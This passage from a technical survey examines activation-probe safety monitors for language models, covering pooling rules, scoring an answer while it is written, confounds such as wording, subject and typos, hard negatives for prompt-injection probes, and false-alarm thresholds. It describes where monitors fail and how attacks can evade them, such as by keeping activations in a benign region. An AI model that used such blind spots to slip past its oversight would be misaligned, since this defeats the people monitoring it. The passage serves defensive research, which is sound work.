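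The rule also has to match how the engineers fitted the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares scoring only the last token with taking the maximum score over all tokens, using directions fitted at the last token in both cases. The maximum had a lower AUROC in every comparison. Activations at other positions differ in ways that fitting at the last token does not account for. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all tokens, so it shows the effect of a mismatch but not how well the maximum would perform with a direction fitted for it.

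Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem in their Gemini experiments. A probe trained with attention pooling and tested with MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The probe trained with MultiMax flagged 7.76% of them.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

A monitor that follows the model's answer has to update its score after every new token. None of the rules above requires going back over the earlier text. For a maximum, the monitor stores the highest value so far, and for rolling means it also keeps the scores in the current window. Attention looks harder because each new token changes the weights of all the others, but Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. If Z is the sum of the exponentials so far and A is the current weighted mean, a new token with attention score a and score s changes them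 to

Z′ = Z + exp(a)

A′ = A + (exp(a) / Z′)(s − A)

The harder problem is training. The labels usually describe a whole exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the model's answer together, but the probe must give a sensible score at every point along the way. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to their training method for Claude. They first averaged the scores z over the latest 16 tokens, so that one spike would not make the whole exchange look harmful:

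z̄ₜ = (1/16)(zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)

They then weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considered the text there:

L = ∑ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / ∑ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ), with the sum over all positions u in the exchange

BCE is the loss that logistic regression uses, σ is the sigmoid function, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

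The weighting handles exchanges with harmless openings. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same chemistry question, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. With equal weights, the harmful exchange's label pushes the opening's scores up and the harmless one's label pushes them down. The probe then gives the opening a 50% probability of harm, although it contains nothing harmful.

Suppose the opening of the harmful exchange scores −3 and the later passage scores +3. Before weighting, the loss at the opening is 3.05, because the exchange is labeled harmful but a negative score indicates a harmless one. With equal weights, the opening would contribute half of that, 1.52. Under the softmax weighting, it has a weight of only 0.0025 and contributes less than 0.01, so training leaves its low score almost unchanged. If the same two scores occurred in a harmless exchange, the mistaken +3 would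 have a weight of 0.9975 and contribute 3.04. This heavy penalty makes sense for a monitor that acts during the answer, since a single false alarm can cut off the rest of the answer.

The weights in each exchange add up to 1, so the method still penalizes a probe that gives low scores to an entire harmful exchange. The position with the least negative score receives the most weight, and training raises that score.

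When the monitor runs, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing one number instead of 16. They tested the two training changes separately and together on recorded jailbreaks. Each change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) independently tests the weighted loss. Ant Group trained several versions of a probe on the same model and data, changing only the training method, and measured how well the scores separated harmful parts of an answer from harmless ones. The average token-level AUROC was 0.9228 with equal weights and 0.9478 with Claude's weighting, which the team reproduced from the paper.

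The same report criticises the weighting because scores are almost random early in training, so a token that happens to score high gets too much weight. Ant Group's version starts with nearly equal weights and strengthens the weighting as the scores spread out. It reached 0.9481, so the early noise seems to do little lasting damage to token-level scores. Ant Group's version did slightly improve the classification of finished answers, raising the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.865 to 0.873.

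Another objection is that the weighting still lets a few technical terms decide the result. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 16-token windows but trains the probe on the average of the eight highest window scores. It also penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong existing probes.

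Their formula does not require the eight windows to be far apart. Consecutive windows overlap by 15 tokens, so eight can fit in a single stretch of 23 tokens. The rule therefore filters out brief spikes, but one dense technical sentence could still raise the score. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still suffers in long professional conversations full of specialist terms. They also found that the penalty could hurt performance when applied to harmful exchanges, where the evidence may be spread over separate passages.

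Guan and colleagues compared pooling rules on answers in progress. They set each threshold using the highest score that every safe answer reached at any point, because a monitor that checks repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. The results for their four probes on Qwen2.5-32B were:

| Pooling rule | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Median point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
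| Rolling means | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% of the way through |
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |

The mean had the highest AUROC on finished answers but raised its alarms later, probably because it averages the high scores on harmful text with the lower scores before it. The last-token rule did worst. During generation, each new token is briefly the last one, so raising an alarm at the first high score is equivalent to taking the maximum over single tokens, and a chance spike on any token can trigger it. The last column does not measure how much harm was prevented, because Guan and colleagues did not record where in each answer the harmful content began.

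### Reading the prompt or the response

The probes in the Gemini study read only the user's input, so they can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. But a prompt does not determine the answer. The model may refuse a harmful request or give a harmful answer to a prompt that looks innocent.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, gives a theoretical reason for not relying on the prompt. If a defence looks at one layer and steps in only when the activation lies outside a region typical of benign requests, an attack can get past it by keeping the activation inside that region. Repeating the check at every token does not help while the activation stays there. Mitra proposes response-time probing, which applies a probe to the first few tokens of the model's answer.

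The argument is sound but follows almost directly from the definition of such a defence. It does not show that response-time probing works, because an attacker might also keep the answer's activations inside the benign region. The paper originally reported strong experimental results for the method, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code had left those results unsupported. Chua and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence for monitoring the answer. They found that some jailbreaks suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but that the signal returned once the model began to reply.

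A monitor that reads only the answer can also miss attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found some attacks whose answers were unclear without the prompt, and others whose harmful content became easier to recognise only once the model began to respond. They therefore switched to classifiers that judge each part of the answer together with the prompt, and human testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt. An activation monitor takes both into account without extra computation, because the answer's activations already depend on the prompt.

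That dependence also lets a monitor score well on typical datasets by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. This works because nearly every harmful answer in those datasets is harmful from its first token, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a text classifier that checks answers as they appear. To detect this shortcut, the HaloGuard team pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, so the two cases differ only in the answer. They also count two errors that do not arise with finished answers: stopping an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping a harmful one after the user has already seen the harmful part.

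Ant Group's team built a benchmark for the same problem. It includes safe refusals of harmful questions, harmful answers that begin with harmless background information, and answers that begin harmlessly and stay safe. Three language models checked the original examples, and a separate step marked the sentence where each harmful answer became unsafe. On the 210 examples that people also verified, SingProbe had a token-level AUROC of 0.960, versus 0.890 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate text classifier. The set is small, and the same team built both the benchmark and SingProbe.

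SingProbe scores the user's intent and the safety of the answer separately. The intent score is the mean of the token scores over the whole answer, since the request stays the same while the model writes. The safety score is the maximum token score, since a single harmful passage makes the answer unsafe.

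## What the score confuses with harm

A high score means a request resembles the harmful training examples along the learned direction. The resemblance may come from what the user wants, but also from the subject, vocabulary, phrasing or source dataset. To find out which of these affect the score, researchers change one, keep the others as constant as they can, and check whether the score changes.

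### Wording and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on public datasets of harmful and benign prompts. The probes correctly classified over 98% of new prompts from the same datasets. A much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, exceeded 95% on most combinations of datasets. The probes' accuracy therefore does not show that they use anything beyond vocabulary.

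Next, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets. The probes flagged between 0% and 17% of the paraphrased versions, so much of the score had depended on the phrasing.

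Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the original prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because counting words also works well on the original prompts.

A fairer test needs training data in which alarming words appear on both sides. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts built this way, with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" next to "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and compared them with classifiers that see only the text, always testing on types of prompt left out of training. Tsatsos then tried the same probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes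 1,319 benign prompts written to sound harmful. The last column gives the share of those prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of one half:

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
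| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest the probes clearly use more than individual words. On OR-Bench their lead over the text-only classifier shrinks from 0.18 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.17 to 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-32B keeps its lead of 0.20. The same probes flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so an operator who measured false positives only on everyday traffic would not notice the problem. Some of the OR-Bench errors may be arguable, since the benchmark's moderation process decided which prompts were benign.

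### The subject of the request

Legitimate and harmful requests often concern the same subject. A security analyst who takes apart a malicious program uses much of the same vocabulary as someone who wants to deploy it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 70 purpose-built pairs of requests to test whether probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. The requests in each pair share a subject and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work.

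Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction for each of five models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from standard datasets, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On a broad test, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. With nothing changed, they gave these results on the pairs:

| Monitored model | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
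|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The scores partly reflect the requested action. In 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But the subject also affects the score. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 7, while a harmful request about tax scores 5 and its partner 3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful tax request also flags the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average error was still 23% to 33%, counting misses and false positives equally.

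Changing the fitting method did not solve the problem either. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, fitted to the same 200 requests, flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Probes trained on broader data did better. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 43 categories, 24 harmful and 19 harmless, and fitted probes that correct the difference of means with a covariance matrix. On three models, with thresholds set on a separate part of that collection, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they flagged fewer harmless requests (5% to 14%) but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. Schwarz changed the data, the pooling rule and the prompt format together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

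Probes trained directly on the pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. But a classifier trained the same way on word counts alone reached 0.955, and adding activations to a text-only classifier brought no measurable gain. The pairs evidently contain patterns in wording that help predict the labels. Language models drafted the pairs, Schwarz alone labeled them, and an automated judge found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of pairs. The study is good evidence that a probe trained on standard datasets can fail badly on legitimate work, but its error rates are not estimates for real traffic.

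### Training on hard negatives

A hard negative is a benign example that closely resembles a harmful one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much hard negatives help. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Researchers usually train injection probes by comparing moments when the agent has just read planted text with other moments in the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath showed that this comparison is too easy. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

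For many of the attacks in the training data, they added two hard negatives. One was the same moment of the same task without the injection, which they call a clean twin. The other was a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added the attacker's request as plain text, labelled as an attack, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over six open models, in applications that the probes had seen during training:

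| Test case | Standard probe | Probe with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notices in attack formatting flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader flagged | 90% | 33% |
| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 95% |

The last row uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. Kale and Vishwanath also changed the classifier. That change alone raised detection from 79% to 91%, but the monitor still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of the formatted notices, so most of the fall in false alarms came from the new data.

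Each kind of example mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. With only the clean twins added, the probe still flagged 89% of the formatted notices, and with only the notices added, it still flagged 37% of the clean twins. Engineers therefore need to know which shortcut a probe has learned before they can choose examples to correct it. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained on hard negatives that included both single prompts and multi-turn conversations.

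The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. There the probe flagged 6% of clean twins and 10% of formatted notices, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It still ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), so a threshold set for the new application could recover some of the missed attacks.

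### Ordinary typos

Language models usually understand a message with a few typing mistakes, but a probe on the same model can fail. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from 29 datasets. Common mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop, were then added to the test prompts, changing an average of 3.3 characters per prompt. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, and moving the threshold could not restore the original performance.

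A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, more than the roughly 35° between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. The disturbance fades to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that uses only the last token is affected mainly by typos near the end of the message.

Probes that pool over the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points. When much heavier noise was spread through the whole text, probes that use attention or maximum pooling lost about 4 points, while a neural probe that averages over all tokens lost 17. Training the last-token probe on prompts with typos raised its detection rate on the damaged prompts to 93.8%.

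Changing where the probe reads the model's activations worked best. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, trained and ran the probe at the end of it, then deleted the added tokens from the model's memory so they could not affect the answer. Detection was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typos. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

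The team tested these probes on only one model and does not claim that its mix of mistakes matches what users type. Operators also have much less to gain from the added text if their probe already pools over the whole message.

### New datasets and new models

A probe can also fail on harmful requests from a source that was not in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and one benign one, and the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets. Two datasets are very little to learn from, so this result is mainly evidence about probes trained that way.

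In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, training probes on all but one and testing them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for a single dataset were hard to predict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks on agents, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

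Many of the datasets contain only harmful or only benign prompts, so identifying the dataset is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly from activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that best identify the datasets. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the directions lowered accuracy, probably because they overlap with the direction that separates harmful from benign prompts.

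Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. When Fomin deleted the sparse-autoencoder features that looked like shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. A new dataset can also contain kinds of attack that the training data does not cover. Text classifiers have gaps too. At a similar false-positive rate, Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but 29% of jailbreaks, while the probe caught 65% and 60%.

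Thresholds transfer even less well than rankings. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Replacing the monitored model reduced performance less. Tsatsos applied each probe trained on a base model, unchanged, to two models developed from that base: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

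This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If a rotation by an angle θ were the only change, and the two groups of activations formed round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. A rotation of 30° would leave 87% of the separation, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.90. On the four reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula gives for their angles, probably because part of the rotation lay in directions that do not affect the projection. The probes still produced more false positives, flagging 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts on the reasoning models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

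One response to the problem of unseen datasets is to prepare the model before the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, again added a short text after the user's message, but this time it told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction, before the model writes anything. They compared this with no added text and with the same instruction using the meaningless labels A and B. The table gives the average detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate over nine datasets, each left out of training in turn:

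| Monitored model | No instruction | Labels A and B | Labels malicious and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |

The instruction with real labels raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Meaningless labels raised it about as much, so asking the model to classify seems to improve the ranking whatever the classes are. Naming the real classes mattered at the strict threshold, especially on Llama, but the probes still missed about half of the attacks or more. The benign prompts came largely from general chat and instruction datasets, so the results do not show whether the instruction reduces false alarms on legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

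### What the request cannot settle

Some errors would remain even with perfect training data. Schwarz writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text of the request, I is the user's intent and C is the context, including the user's role and whether they have permission. An activation monitor has access only to T, and to intent and context only as far as the text expresses them.

Suppose 100 people send exactly the same request for help testing a company's login page for weaknesses. The company has hired 95 of them, and the other five want to break in. Identical text produces identical activations, so all 100 requests get the same score. The monitor either flags the 95 legitimate users or misses the five intruders, and changing the direction, layer or pooling rule cannot separate the two groups. Asking users to state that they have permission does not help much, because an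 intruder can type the same sentence.

Prompt injection is easier to detect in this respect. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text containing instructions for the agent to do something other than what its user requested. The user's request is normally part of the same conversation, so the model's input usually contains the information needed to tell the injection from the request.

For security work, the missing information has to come from outside the conversation. An operator could verify who the user is, who owns the system and what the owner has permitted, for example by checking a signed testing agreement and recording it on the account. Schwarz recommends using such authenticated evidence directly in the decision. Other controls should stay on even when the score is low, and a high score alone should not override trusted information about the user. Schwarz did not test a complete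 system built this way.

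## Setting the threshold within a false-alarm budget

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more benign ones, so many operators begin with a false-alarm budget, the highest false-positive rate (FPR) they will accept. How small the budget must be depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90%, it catches 90 of them. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or about one in 112. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of alarms that are true is

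π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to stricter false-positive rates:

| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The TPR stays at 90% here to isolate the effect of the FPR. On a real monitor, raising the threshold lowers both. Even so, a higher TPR cannot make up for a high FPR. At an FPR of 1%, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas halving the FPR would nearly double it.

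The base rate is uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic, and at that rate 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. The 8% covers malicious queries of all kinds, so the base rate is probably far lower for a monitor that targets one grave threat, such as help with biological weapons.

A small error in the estimated FPR can also add many false alarms when volume is high. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. An FPR of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to the analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the number rises to about 750, but a test set with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would hardly reveal the difference.

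### Choosing the alarm unit

A false-alarm budget of 1% could mean 1% of tokens, requests, conversations, tasks or accounts. The operator has to choose this alarm unit before setting the threshold, because false alarms accumulate over every chance the monitor has to raise one.

Suppose an agent reads ten web pages during a benign task, and the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each page. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

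1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a monitor has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5% per page and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-page task is 64.2%. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-page task, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.5% per page. Even a strict FPR of 0.05% per request gives about a 1% chance of a false alarm over a conversation of 20 requests.

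In practice, the chances of a false alarm are rarely independent, since the pages or messages in one task tend to share a subject. The rate per task stays at 5% if the same tasks set off all ten alarms together and reaches 50% if no two alarms fall in the same task. Gao points out that even an exact FPR per page does not determine where in this range a monitor lies. The operator has to take the highest score in each benign task and set the threshold from those maxima.

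In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate in this way for whole outputs, counting an output as one false alarm no matter how many of its steps cross the threshold. Gao argues that a single output can still be too small a unit for agents. An agent may make several attempts at one task, so an operator who pays for reviews by the task needs to set the false-alarm budget per task.

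Running several monitors together has the same effect. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four text classifiers and three activation monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. When either of two monitors could raise an alarm, pairs flagged 1.5% to 1.9% of benign prompts. When both thresholds were raised to keep each pair within 1%, none of the 21 pairs did better than the best single monitor.

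### Quantiles and weighted errors

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score a sample of benign units and take a quantile of the scores. For a budget of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. Karne did this with 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The sample has to be nearly free of harmful requests as well as large. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an operator can use unlabelled traffic with little effect on the threshold. If 8% are harmful, they could fill the top 1% of scores, and the threshold would be far too high. Karne removed conversations that WildChat had marked as toxic.

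The sample also has to resemble the traffic the monitor will receive in deployment. On benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, Karne's WildChat thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% instead of 1%. Keeping to 1% there required stricter thresholds, which caught fewer harmful requests. The test included 344 harmful requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another. A linear probe missed 270 of them with the WildChat threshold and 326 with the LMSYS one. Allowing an FPR of 10% on WildChat reduced the misses to 107, but flagged ten times as many benign prompts.

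Even with a representative sample, a threshold set at a sample quantile exceeds the false-alarm budget about half the time. The sample's top scores are sometimes lower than the population's, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, with about 500 benign cases per dataset, then set a threshold for each with a budget of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%.

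A second method has no fixed budget. The operator gives each kind of error a weight and chooses the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

weighted error = ∑ wᵢ eᵢ / ∑ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ is its weight. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on hard negatives. Their reasons were that real attacks are very rare and that flagging an occasional hard negative is acceptable. The validation data contained no hard negatives, however, so the weight of 2 affected the comparison between monitors but not the thresholds.

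Suppose three thresholds have these error rates on the validation data:

| Threshold | FPR on ordinary traffic | Misses | 50 × FPR + 5 × misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 20% | 105 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 12% | 85 |
| Low | 2% | 8% | 140 |

The middle threshold is best with one point of false positives weighted the same as ten points of misses. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 0.4 points of false positives, equivalent to 4 points of misses, but removes 8 points of misses.

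These weights make the FPR count ten times as much as the miss rate, but if 100 in a million requests are harmful, a single miss still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. One miss adds 1 percentage point to the miss rate, while one false alarm adds only 0.0001 points to the FPR. An operator who thinks in terms of individual cases should do this conversion from cases to rates before choosing weights.

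The choice of weights matters a great deal. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then changed it to 5 because the monitors missed too much. For the probe they selected, the change had these effects:

| Test data | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long benign prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
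| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

Part of the difference may come from the probe itself, because the team also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs. An FPR of 0.7% still means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, so an operator would be unlikely to want to block a user based on this score alone.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

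Tong and colleagues developed a method that keeps the true FPR within the budget with a chosen confidence. The operator sorts the scores of m independent benign units and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, which is called an order statistic. Only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm, so r − 1 of the sample scores would raise one.

The threshold breaks a budget of α only if it lies below the top share α of the benign population, which means that fewer than r of the m sample scores fell inside that share. Each score falls inside it with probability α, so the chance of breaking the budget is

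P = ∑ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, with the sum over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of m. The operator uses the largest r for which P is at most δ, the accepted risk of a bad threshold. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

The strictest possible choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. It fails only if all m scores missed the top share α, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

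m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a false-alarm budget of 5% requires at least 59 benign units, a budget of 1% requires 299, and a budget of 0.05% requires 5,990. With fewer units, the method gives no threshold. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee good detection, because the highest benign score may exceed most harmful scores.

The formula applies only if the units are independent. Fifty-nine conversations on the same task, or 59 rewordings of one request, contain much less information than 59 independent units. The operator also has to fix the probe before scoring the sample and leave the sample out of training.

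Conformal methods offer a weaker promise in exchange for a lower threshold: the FPR stays within the budget on average over many possible samples. Schirmer and colleagues use a general form called conformal risk control. For false alarms, it allows k of the n benign units in the sample to raise an alarm as long as

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A new benign unit is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands in the top k + 1, which puts it above the threshold, is (k + 1) / (n + 1). A budget of 5% therefore requires a sample of at least 19 units, and a budget of 1% requires at least 99.

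With 100 independent benign units and a budget of 5%, the three methods that start from a budget compare as follows, assuming no tied scores:

| Method | Sample units above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Certified order statistic | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

An average over many samples gives little assurance to an operator who sets one threshold from a single sample and keeps it for months. The certified threshold is more likely to stay within the budget, but it uses less than half of the budget on average and so catches fewer harmful requests. With a larger sample, it can use more of the budget.

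Bista and colleagues measured how much conformal thresholds vary in phishing and spam classifiers. When the threshold was set on 100 legitimate emails with a budget of 1%, the FPR of a fine-tuned BERT model averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so some samples gave an FPR above the budget. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

The same paper also compared the conformal threshold with one tuned on validation data in the usual way. For Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to give each email a probability, the usual threshold had a false-positive rate of 4.0% against a target of 1%. The conformal threshold lowered this to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. BERT gave 1,176, and the conformal threshold lowered its false-positive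 rate only from 0.8% to 0.6%. A linear probe's scores are nearly continuous, so its benefit would probably be closer to BERT's.

Schirmer and colleagues tested conformal risk control while a model was still writing. They also tested a version with a high-confidence guarantee, which serves a similar purpose to the certified order statistic. Their monitor used scores from separate verifier models instead of activations, and it raised an alarm when the estimated probability that the output was safe or correct fell too low. They compared both versions with e-valuators, a more complex method that trains an estimator for each step of the output.

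On math problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, both versions kept false alarms within the budget and raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but did so much later, and one of them exceeded the budget on Mistral at the 5% and 10% levels.

On harmful conversations, false alarms again stayed within the budget, but detection depended on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly every harmful output with a verifier trained on similar data to spot harm token by token, and fewer than 80% with the general-purpose Llama Guard on conversations with human testers.

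Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitor on the Mistral solutions using the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own tokens instead of the verifier, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm budget of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% using the verifier. The budgets in that comparison ranged from 5% to 50%, far higher than a service with rare harmful requests could tolerate.

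The operator can use the same method to limit misses instead, by counting misses in a sample of harmful outputs and accepting whatever FPR results. In either case, scores may rise or fall systematically as an output gets longer, which a single threshold does not account for. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a threshold that instead varies over time, following the average and spread of the scores in successful runs. Control charts for conversations also need limits that take time into account, but in a different way.

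### Four monitors under a fixed budget

Gao applied the certified order statistic to four monitoring tasks at 95% confidence, with false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. Each monitor also had to reach a true-positive rate of at least 80% at both budgets, a requirement set before the threshold analysis.

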